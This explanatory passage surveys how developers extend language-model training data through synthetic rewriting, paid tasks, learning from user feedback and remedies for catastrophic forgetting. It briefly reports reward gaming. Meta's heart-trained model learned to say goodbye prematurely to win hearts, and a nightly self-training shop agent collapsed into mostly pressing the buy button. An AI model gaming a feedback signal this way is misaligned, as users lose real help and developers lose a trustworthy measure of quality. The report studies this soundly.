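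Rewriting is also cheap. Tramel estimates that current chips can produce a billion such tokens for $0.75 to $3.70, so 300 trillion would cost roughly $225,000 to $1.1 million. Nvidia sells the chips, but other groups ran most of the experiments. The main limit is variety, because gains flatten when a developer uses a single style of rewriting. The Kimi K2 team in China found that ten different rewrites, each read once, worked at least as well as one rewrite read ten times.

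In coding, developers can do more than rewrite existing data, because they can run the code a model produces. Nvidia built a 340-billion-token code dataset partly by having a model translate programs from one programming language to another. Synthetic worked solutions can also prepare a model for later reinforcement learning (RL). In one experiment that Tramel cites, researchers pretrained a model on a mixture that was one-fifth reasoning data, mostly mathematics. After RL, the model scored 32% on a coding test, compared with 13% for a model without that data.

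Rephrasing a text can't add facts it lacks. If every page about a charting library describes last year's version, ten rewrites of each page will too. Information about the current version has to come from newer text, which a fresh crawl usually supplies.

### Private text and licensed text

Much text lies outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments. Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, at about 4.5 tokens each, or some 165 trillion tokens a year. Adding all closed platforms and messaging apps to the public web might bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but if data use keeps growing at its current rate, this would delay running out by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will gain even that much, because training on private messages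 would seriously breach privacy, the text is probably of poor quality, and the data is split among competing companies.

OpenMined estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01% of all data, with more than 180 zettabytes (180 billion terabytes) left. This estimate is weak evidence of how much training text remains, because the total covers data of every kind, and much of it is presumably video, machine logs and copies of other files.

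Licensing doesn't add much data. Tramel estimates that large forums could supply 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text, and publishers of news, books and academic work 0.1 to 1 trillion. These amounts are tiny compared with 300 trillion, so a developer that buys licences is paying for quality or legal safety.

The better argument for private data is that it covers subjects the web barely covers. The newsletter writer willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, observes that AI systems nearly always do worst on subjects where the web has little coverage and the data is private, expensive or not digitised. A developer can get data such as hospital records and laboratory notebooks by signing a contract with the institution that holds it, without first releasing a product there. The contract might be slow and expensive, but the resulting data would still be curated.

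### Paying for tasks

Paying people to write ordinary text would be an impractical way to add volume. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers instead pay experts to create training tasks, such as difficult problems whose answers can be graded reliably.

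One such task can produce a lot of training text, because the model writes most of it. Suppose a company has a million tasks, the model attempts each one 100 times, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. That produces a trillion tokens. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain report, the tasks would cost $200 million to $2 billion. Willdepue argues that RL gave developers a reprieve from the limits of web text in this way, by letting them train on a new kind of data, tasks with gradable answers.

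At $200 to $2,000 each, tasks are expensive as data but affordable for a frontier company. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. One per cent of that would buy between 250,000 and 2.5 million tasks. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues expected spending on data to overtake spending on compute if data ever became the bottleneck, and data spending evidently has a lot of room to rise.

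Nobody outside these companies can say how much of the compute goes to RL. Brockman's $50 billion covers everything, including running models for customers. SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that the big gains in capability were coming from more RL compute and that the laboratories were "laser focused" on increasing it. This fits the rapid progress in coding and mathematics, but it isn't a measurement of RL's share. The published shares for Olmo 3 and Composer 2.5 don't establish the share for general-purpose frontier models, because neither is one.

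Tasks become less useful for training as models improve, and fewer people can write new ones at the limit of the models' ability. In fields where answers can be checked automatically, models can write many of the new tasks themselves. In fields without automatic checking, such as management or nursing, a developer may struggle to find a trustworthy grader at any price, and this shortage looks more serious than the shortage of web pages.

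### The stock compared with daily use

Deployed models process a large amount of text compared with the stock of 300 trillion tokens that Epoch estimates. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the services connecting customers' software to Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026. At that rate, they process about 46 trillion tokens a day and match Epoch's estimate in six and a half days.

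Google has also published totals for all its products, including Search and the Gemini app. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) gives the figures for each May, and Google (2025) gives the October 2025 figure.

| Date | Tokens a month, all Google products | Time to equal 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | 2.6 years |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion | 19 days |
| October 2025 | over 1,300 trillion | 7 days |
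| May 2026 | over 3,200 trillion | under 3 days |

Google's totals count everything its models process, and people write very little of that, so the totals don't mean that Google collects a new internet's worth of training data twice a week. Google doesn't publish how much of the text its models read and how much they write, but anything the models write is synthetic text, with the limits described above.

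Much of what the models read is repetition. Suppose a coding agent works through 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of code and error messages to the session. The final record is 100,000 tokens long. But the agent goes back over the whole record at every step, so it processes

$$2000\times(1+2+\dots+50)=2.55\ \text{million tokens}$$

If the published total includes each re-reading, it is more than 25 times the length of the record. Customers' volumes also suggest software running in loops. Pichai said in July that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens over the past year. One customer would need about 114,000 people typing eight hours every day to produce a trillion tokens in a year.

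A better comparison starts with what people type. OpenMined reports that ChatGPT's users were sending around 2.5 billion prompts a day when it had about 700 million weekly users. If an average prompt has 100 tokens, which is a guess, that is 250 billion tokens a day, and reaching 300 trillion would take more than three years. Some of those tokens are pasted from documents already on the web, and others are repetitive because thousands of people ask for help with the same homework. Companies also can't train on all of it, because many business contracts forbid it and some users opt out.

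Token counts are a poor measure of how useful deployment data is, since a short correction can be the most useful part of a long session. A few million corrections could be more useful than a trillion tokens of conversation. A company with a billion users will never run short of corrections, but it may not be able to pick them out.

### What developers do when text runs short

A developer that runs short of public text has cheaper options than learning from users. It can rephrase the text it has, buy more practice tasks, or keep the dataset fixed and make the model larger, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They calculate that undertraining can deliver gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute split well between model size and data, before progress levels off. If compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently has, that equals a little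 over three years of growth, although the larger models cost more to run. Scarcity of text is therefore only a weak reason to expect more reliance on deployment, even though it is a good reason to expect less reliance on web pages.

Like Silver and Sutton, Villalobos and colleagues think that learning from the real world will "probably become necessary at some point" if models are to surpass human knowledge of the world. They count messages from users, sensor readings and the results of experiments as real-world data. But their argument is about what text leaves out, so it would be just as strong if the web were much larger.

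AI companies can also get records of real work from their own staff. Pichai said in May 2026 that Google's staff were putting more than 3 trillion tokens a day through its AI developer tools, up from half a trillion in March, and that this had created "a powerful feedback loop" for improving Gemini 3.5. He didn't say whether the company trained on those sessions or just used them to find faults. If it did train on them, its engineers could supply much of the data it would want from outside programmers, with far fewer consent problems. Their sessions would be much less useful for learning what a nurse or a shopkeeper needs.

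## Experiments that train models on user conversations

Chatbot users often correct the chatbot but rarely rate its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. To learn from the other 99.9%, a developer has to infer whether an answer helped by looking at what the user did next, such as rephrasing the request, fixing the code, saying thanks or leaving.

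### What a follow-up message reveals

Written feedback is far more common than hearts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages retried a request with feedback, and 1% expressed approval. The rest opened a conversation (27%), made a new request (40%) or repeated a request without feedback (5%). After the fifth turn, 83% were retries with feedback, probably because most satisfied users had left by then.

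To use such messages, a developer has to assume that people intervene to get something better. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states this as an inequality. If $R$ is the user's satisfaction with an answer, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{answer after feedback})-R(\text{answer before})\right]>0$$

Training on user feedback can fail in individual cases, since the model may misread the feedback or the user may be moving on to the next step. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a model judge which complaints in real conversations should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, and it picked 47.9%.

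*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a model to split each user reply into parts. In real conversations, about 19% of the parts named something that any correct answer needed, 43% expressed a preference that suited some situations, and 38% gave no reliable direction. So only about a fifth of what users write back is a good reason to change a model's default behaviour.

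### Training towards hearts

Han and colleagues took the simplest approach, training a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to estimate the probability that a user would give an answer a heart. They collected a million examples from Meta AI, oversampled so that a tenth had hearts, and treated answers without hearts as negative examples. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, which makes the predictor useful for testing a model before release.

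The predictor then supplied one of three rewards for training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from paid annotators' judgements. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and was trained on the best-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The weights were fixed at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

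Meta randomly assigned users to the three resulting models, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The 28% rise was from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The 9.7% rise is only just distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval from under 1% to 19%.

Because of the random assignment, this is strong evidence that feedback from real users can change a large model's behaviour, but not that it improved the model. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. The predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the biggest gains came in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often reacted to farewells with a heart. At the higher weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said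 goodbye before the user had finished.

### Rewriting the answers that users rejected

A written complaint contains more information than a missing heart, and Jin and colleagues used it to produce a better answer. They gave a model its earlier answer together with the user's complaint and asked for a revision. The revision $y^+$ and the original $y^-$ form a pair, and a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the revision by maximising

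$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and $x$ is the conversation so far. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model responds to each pair. The persona $p$ is a short summary of the user's tastes that a model writes from their past conversations. With the persona in the prompt, the model can learn to give statistics to users who like them without giving them to everyone.

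Many requests are not followed by a complaint. For each of these, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model, a network trained to score answers, used the persona to rank them. The highest- and lowest-ranked answers formed the pair.

Jin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. To test it, they had OpenAI's o3 play each user and compare the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations kept out of training. The model won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on the revisions. When they repeated the procedure with revisions written without the complaint, the model still won 46.3%. About 70% of the gain therefore needed no user feedback, only users' prompts and a reward model.

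On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test in which a model compares answers, the complaints made little difference. The score rose from 20.9 to 34.7 without them and to 35.2 with them. Personas also added little to the method that ranks 64 answers, which scored 77.0 without them and 77.9 with them. Feedback helped mainly on tests of what a particular user would like.

Ten human judges also chose the trained models over the original Llama about 73% of the time, though that comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the rest of the training. The gains also depended heavily on a reward model, trained beforehand, that discarded bad revisions and so in effect determined which user feedback was used. Scores on the user test rose 23.4 points with this filter and 2.5 points without it.

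The data also pair users' messages with answers the users never saw. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama. A complaint that ChatGPT's answer was too vague may therefore follow a Llama answer that wasn't too vague.

In a separate experiment on reasoning, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, and average accuracy on four tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The error locations came from a curated dataset in which people had marked them, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of written feedback in general than for the value of deployment.

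### Learning from hindsight

Rewriting an answer takes extra computing, and Li and colleagues point out that it also teaches the model every incidental change of wording. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by scoring the words the model has already written. It adapts the method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, in which a model that has read feedback, such as an error message, teaches a copy of itself that hasn't. The adapted version uses the user's next message as the feedback.

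Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's answer and $o$ the user's next message. The method works as follows.

1. The model writes $y$ after reading $x$.
2. The user replies with $o$.
3. The same model reads $x$ again, this time with $o$ in the prompt and a note that it is a future message to use as guidance. The model writes nothing new, but computes how likely each token of $y$ now is.
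4. Training moves the model's probabilities without $o$ towards its probabilities with $o$.

The objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|t)=\sum_k q_k\ln(q_k/t_k)$, measures how far the probabilities $q$ are from the probabilities $t$, and is zero when they are the same. The bar over the second $\pi$ means that training treats the teacher as fixed, so only the model without the reply moves. The direction of the update depends on a score for each token. If the model gives token $y_i$ of its answer a probability of $q(y_i)$ without the reply and $t(y_i)$ with it, then

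$$A_i=\ln\frac{t(y_i)}{q(y_i)},\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\ln q(y_i)\Big]$$

Training reinforces a token if the reply makes it more likely ($A_i$ is positive) and suppresses it if the reply makes it less likely.

Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that it should have answered only YES or NO. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic for the token after YES.

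| Next token | Without the reply | With the reply | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.75 | 0.06 | −2.53 |
| End of answer | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.50 |
| Full stop | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.22 |

The divergence at this position is

$$0.75\times2.53-0.20\times1.50+0.05\times0.22\approx1.60$$

A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If training could adjust these three scores directly, a step of size 1 would change the score of token $k$ by $q_k(A_k+\mathrm{KL})$, where $q_k$ is the token's probability without the reply. The changes would be −0.69 for the comma, +0.62 for ending the answer and +0.07 for the full stop. They would raise the probability of ending the answer after YES from 20% to 46% and lower the probability of a comma from 75% to 47%. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes weights that the model also uses for other questions, so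 the habit of obeying such instructions can carry over to them.

The probability of the word YES would hardly change, because the complaint had nothing to do with whether water is wet. If that probability were 0.80 without the reply and 0.82 with it, the word's score would be only 0.02. Scores are also small when the user changes the subject. If the model has just drafted an email and the user's next message asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities of the words in the email stay almost the same, so the model has little to learn.

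There is a theoretical case that this procedure gives users what they want. Suppose that the model takes account of the reply exactly as Bayes' rule would, and that users choose their replies with probability proportional to $p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}$, where $r$ is a hidden reward. Then

$$\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,o)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\ln\frac{p(o\mid x,y)}{p(o\mid x)}=r(x,y,o)-\ln Z(x,y)$$

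where $Z$ is a normalising term. Averaged over replies, a high score for an answer means a high reward for the user, apart from that term. Kleine Buening and colleagues call both assumptions idealised. Even if they held, the reward would be the user's own, so a user who preferred a false answer would pull the model towards it. They also warn that the method can't by itself tell well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

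For the main experiment, they used 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. These gave about 50,000 sets of $x$, $y$ and $o$. For comparison, they trained on 14,000 conversations picked at random.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, selected | Qwen3-8B, selected | Qwen3-8B, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
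| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Raw conversations did little harm, which is encouraging, but most of the gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points is about six more correct answers. Two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged answers halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because older and weaker models had written some of those answers, so the useful information was in the users' replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test whether spending the same computing on curated data would have worked better.

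The method helped less when Li and colleagues used it as a baseline on MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered a 14-billion-weight Ministral model's from 49.8 to 48.7. Their own method, which trains one set of add-on weights on corrections that apply to everyone and another on conditional preferences, reached 55.9 and 53.2 respectively. These results fit the view that a model shouldn't treat everything a user says as a correction, although the researchers may have tuned their own method more carefully than the baseline.

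Companies can combine the hindsight method with records of what people did. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues first reward a shopping agent for giving a high rank to the product the customer eventually bought. They then apply the hindsight method to customers' objections, discarding messages that only changed the subject. A purchase reliably indicates success but comes late, while an objection can immediately explain what was wrong with a recommendation.

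### Learning from the code that users keep

When users write code, their files often show what they wanted, so there is no need to interpret what they say. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained the autocomplete model in CodeBuddy, Tencent Cloud's coding assistant. When the assistant suggests code, the system records the code immediately before and after the cursor and tracks what the programmer leaves between these two blocks. Once the programmer changes either block or moves to another file, the system treats the text in between as the right answer.

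This often includes far more than one suggestion should contain. A second language model therefore cuts the text down to the part the programmer needed at that moment, and the system filters out faulty code and passwords. The autocomplete model then learns to produce the remaining text $c$ by minimising

$$-\sum_t\log P_\theta(c_t\mid \text{code before},\text{code after},c_{<t})$$

In some examples the correct output is empty, which teaches the model when not to interrupt. With 50,000 examples, one with an empty output for every ten others worked best. With a larger share, the model made too few suggestions.

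The model had 6.7 billion weights. Over five months, the share of its suggestions that Tencent Cloud's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. External users, who had not supplied the training data, accepted 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the version trained on ordinary data. These gains are large, and the external result makes it unlikely that the model had only learned one company's habits.

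The increase in acceptance is hard to attribute, though, because the engineers kept changing how they extracted, filtered and mixed the examples during the five months. Acceptance also rises if a model makes fewer, safer suggestions, and the training examples affected both when the model made suggestions and how long they were. The share of all code that came from the assistant is harder to inflate in this way, and it rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%, a relative increase of 9%, compared with 39% for acceptance.

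CodeBuddy's more than 10,000 users each make 273 requests a day, or about 2.7 million in total, so the 50,000 examples amount to less than 2% of one day's requests. Dong and colleagues found that offline scores on Python generally improved as they raised the number of examples from 30,000 to 200,000. The model imitates what people wrote, although the researchers describe the method as learning from experience. It can learn a company's unpublished conventions and its programmers' temporary workarounds, but this training gives it no direct way to find a solution that none of them used.

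### Nightly updates and polite users

Programmers have a reason to fix an assistant's bad suggestion because their code has to work, but a shopper can thank the assistant and leave without correcting it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how this affects a model that trains every night on its own work. The model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, handled 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A judge picked the attempts that looked successful, and overnight training on them changed a small set of add-on weights. The model was then scored from 0 to 100 on tasks kept out of training.

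When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In runs lasting a year, a model that judged itself and also received the user's reaction ended with a score of 5. Add-ons meant to preserve earlier learning didn't prevent the decline.

Kongsilp then used a separate frozen model as the judge, giving it only the request and the user's reaction. This worked reasonably well when the simulated users were blunt. With more realistic users, three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. The judge had classified messages such as a shopper's warm thank-you for trying as full approval, even though the shopper then left with nothing.

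A stricter judge first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook polite complaints and departures for success 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% before. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached when the judge knew the true outcome. By day 60, those four had dropped to between 9 and 22, even though at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. Users rarely gave clear approval, so these runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the judge that knew the outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the drop open and suggests testing whether it also occurs when the judge that knows the outcome is limited to two lessons a day.

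The effect a bad lesson can have is clearest on the first night, because all the runs started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate judge of reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended near zero. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run never learned anything. Kongsilp also reports a correlation of −0.81 between a run's final score and the share of its lessons that were failures, but this is partly circular because a collapsed model produces more failures.

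The model learned a very simple skill, which was mostly to press the buy button. It completed a purchase in 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of training with the true outcome, but its purchases matched the requests no better. One bad night might do less damage to a subtler skill, or to a model that trains on thousands of users at once.

In a second setting, a customer-service benchmark called τ²-bench, simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked, and they often sincerely thanked it for work that had failed. The judge read their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. A model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on customers' reactions, went from completing 23% of tasks to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered the overall score, to 13%, and with three runs each,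 the difference between the two methods isn't statistically significant. The difference was clear on airline tasks, where the model completed 35% with true outcomes and 2% with customers' reactions. Adding more users would not fix this problem if most of them can't see the mistakes.

### Fixed logs and live loops

An offline log is a stored set of conversations that doesn't change during training. In a live loop, the updated model answers the next users, and their reactions train the next update. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, likewise separate learning during deployment from analysis between deployments, and treat repeated redeployment as a further stage that joins the two. Most of the evidence from real users comes from logs.

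| Study | Largest trained model | Feedback | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 70 billion weights | Hearts from real users | Log, followed by a live test |
| Jin and colleagues | 8 billion | Real replies, simulated for mathematics | Log |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | 8 billion | Real replies; simulated replies | Log for real users; live loop for simulated ones |
| Dong and colleagues | 6.7 billion | Code that real users kept | Logs, with the method revised over five months |
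| Kongsilp | 1.7 billion | Simulated reactions | Live loop |

WildChat users were reacting to older versions of ChatGPT, so the log doesn't record Qwen3's own mistakes. A live loop would fix this, but it can also amplify errors. If Meta had kept retraining on hearts, the model might have said goodbye more and more often, or users might have grown tired of it and stopped rewarding it. One round of training can't show which would have happened. Jin and colleagues expect a live loop to bring major gains, but they haven't tested it.

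The live loops in these experiments used simulated users, who are easier to learn from. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% with real ones, and the gap remained when they compared similar tasks. In one test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, Qwen3-4B learned a simulated user's preference for short, casual answers and beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. But a single model, Qwen3-8B, both wrote the user's complaints and judged the comparisons. Cursor's system is an important test outside the laboratory because it runs a live loop with paying customers.

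### Gains for users and for frontier models

Standard benchmarks may miss some of what users gain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had Gemini 3 Flash repair them, with and without feedback. They then took the cases where only the repair with feedback had fixed the error and asked a stronger Gemini model which answer was better. It chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. With real conversations the figure was 34%, though that number is less certain because human and automatic checks often disagreed on whether a repair had worked. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also use models as judges, so small gains on them could hide larger gains for users. Hearts can instead overstate gains, as the fall in Meta's helpfulness score suggests.

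The same experiment suggests how feedback might help stronger models, although it only put the feedback in the prompt and didn't train any model. In real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of users' complaints without seeing them and 89% with them. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. Gemini gained fewer percentage points because it could already find most of the problems itself, but feedback removed 63% of its remaining failures, compared with 36% for Qwen. A frontier model may therefore need user feedback less often but still depend on it to correct mistakes it can't find itself.

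## Experiments on updating a model without erasing what it knows

Training a model on a user's correction is worthwhile only if the model stays good at everything else, and neural networks often get worse at other tasks when they are updated. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, and its score on a different set of factual questions fell by 89%. Several remedies greatly reduce this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in small models. A simpler alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model the new information in its input.

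### Why new training overwrites old abilities

Suppose a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ for the input $(x_1,x_2)$. Task A has the input $(1,1)$ and the right answer 2. Task B has the input $(1,0)$ and the right answer 3. Both weights start at 1, so the model gets A right but outputs 1 on B.

Now a developer trains it on B alone. The second input is 0, so changing $w_2$ wouldn't help, and training raises $w_1$ until B comes out right:

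$$(1,1)\to(3,1):\qquad \text{B: } 1\to 3,\qquad \text{A: } 2\to 4$$

The model has learned B and lost A, although the weights $(3,-1)$ would fit both, giving 2 on A and 3 on B. Training on B didn't find them because the model's output on B doesn't depend on $w_2$.

Even in a real network with billions of weights, each weight serves many skills, and a batch of data about one subject doesn't show the damage that training on it does to other skills. The danger is greatest when the new data is narrow, as in a personal update trained only on one session. A developer that retrains once per release can mix user conversations with all its other data.

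### Replay and penalties

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes some old data into the new. If the developer alternates between A and B, the tiny model converges to $(3,-1)$.

Researchers measure the benefit by training a model on $K$ tasks in a row. Let $a_k$ be its accuracy on task $k$ just after it has trained on that task, and $b_k$ its accuracy on the same task at the end of the series. Backward transfer is the average change over the earlier tasks:

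$$\frac{(b_1-a_1)+(b_2-a_2)+\dots+(b_{K-1}-a_{K-1})}{K-1}$$

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion weights lost 13.9 points to forgetting without replay. With a replay budget of just 1%, and the model's own answers in place of the stored ones, it lost 2.3 points. That loss was 46% smaller than with ordinary replay, which implies that the model lost about 4.2 points with ordinary replay. Ordinary replay therefore prevented about 70% of the forgetting.

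Lin and colleagues object that replay scales badly, because a model with more experience has more to rehearse and modern models go through many stages of training, each of which teaches things that need preserving. The 1% result makes the first point less worrying for a company that still has its old data. Choosing the 1% is harder, because nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model can do.

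Another remedy needs no old data while the model trains on the new task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight in proportion to $F_i$, an estimate of how much the old tasks depend on it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

In the tiny model, task A depends equally on both weights. With a squared-error loss, $F_i=1$ and $\lambda=2$, training stops at $(2,1)$, where the model is wrong by 1 on both tasks. A stronger penalty would protect A but leave B unlearned. The weights that solve both tasks are 2.8 from the starting point, while the ones that erase A are only 2 away, so a penalty on distance can steer training away from the best solution.

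Experiments in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) support this doubt. In a small network, three measures of how far the weights had moved, one of them weighted in the style of EWC, explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. The change in the model's outputs on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, explained 96%.

### Training on the model's own outputs

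Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either RL or supervised training on given answers. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, RL had left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised training had lowered them. The gap was widest for mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp drop in the benchmark scores.

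Their small network shows how this can happen. It looks at a handwritten digit and only has to name some digit that is even or odd to match, so a picture of a 4 has five right answers. Suppose the network gives "4" a probability of 0.80, "8" 0.09, "0" 0.01 and "7" 0.10 (the numbers are invented). RL samples from these answers and reinforces the even ones, which removes "7" and scales up the rest. The divergence of the new outputs from the old ones is

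$$\ln\frac{1}{0.9}\approx0.11$$

Now suppose a supervised dataset happens to label every even digit "0". The network can reach a perfect score this way too, but the divergence is

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.01}\approx4.6$$

Both versions have learned the task, but the second has changed far more than the task required. When Shenfeld and colleagues built a supervised dataset from the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from keeping the model close to what it already does, which happens automatically because RL trains on the model's own outputs.

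*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Its measure of forgetting included two tests of safety behaviour. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most cases.

One of their comparisons resembles release-cycle retraining, in which a developer trains on a released model's successful sessions. The researchers had the starting model write answers, kept the correct ones, and trained the model on them for two passes. This still caused more forgetting than RL for a similar gain, because the model moved away from the version that had written the answers. Having the model write fresh answers at the start of each pass substantially reduced forgetting. A company that updates its model every few hours already gets fresh answers from its users'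 sessions, so in this respect frequent updates are safer than a long training run on an old log.

The divergence explanation is incomplete, however. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its old abilities even though its outputs had diverged further than the supervised model's. Supervised training had rearranged more of the internal components that the old task relied on.

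Supervised training doesn't always do badly either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two models that learned from answers written by a larger Qwen model. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights forgot much less than Gemma 3, which is from a different family, and beat the RL models on a test of graduate-level science. Style may partly explain the difference in forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier mathematically and finds that even entirely correct demonstrations can cause forgetting when training also fits their style.

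This matters for deployment data because people don't write like models. The code that programmers keep and the corrections they type are supervised examples that come from outside the model. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) offers a way around this problem by treating demonstrations much as the hindsight method treats user replies, so the model learns from an example without copying its wording.

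On-policy training also can't make a bad lesson good, as the collapses in Kongsilp's simulated shop showed.

### Updating a few memory slots

Another approach is to change so few weights that the update erases little of what the model knows. In the two-weight example, this would give task B a third weight that task A never uses. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer in the middle of their model with a pool of a million memory slots. For each token, the model runs four parallel searches and looks up only 32 slots in each, so most of the pool is unused for any given token.

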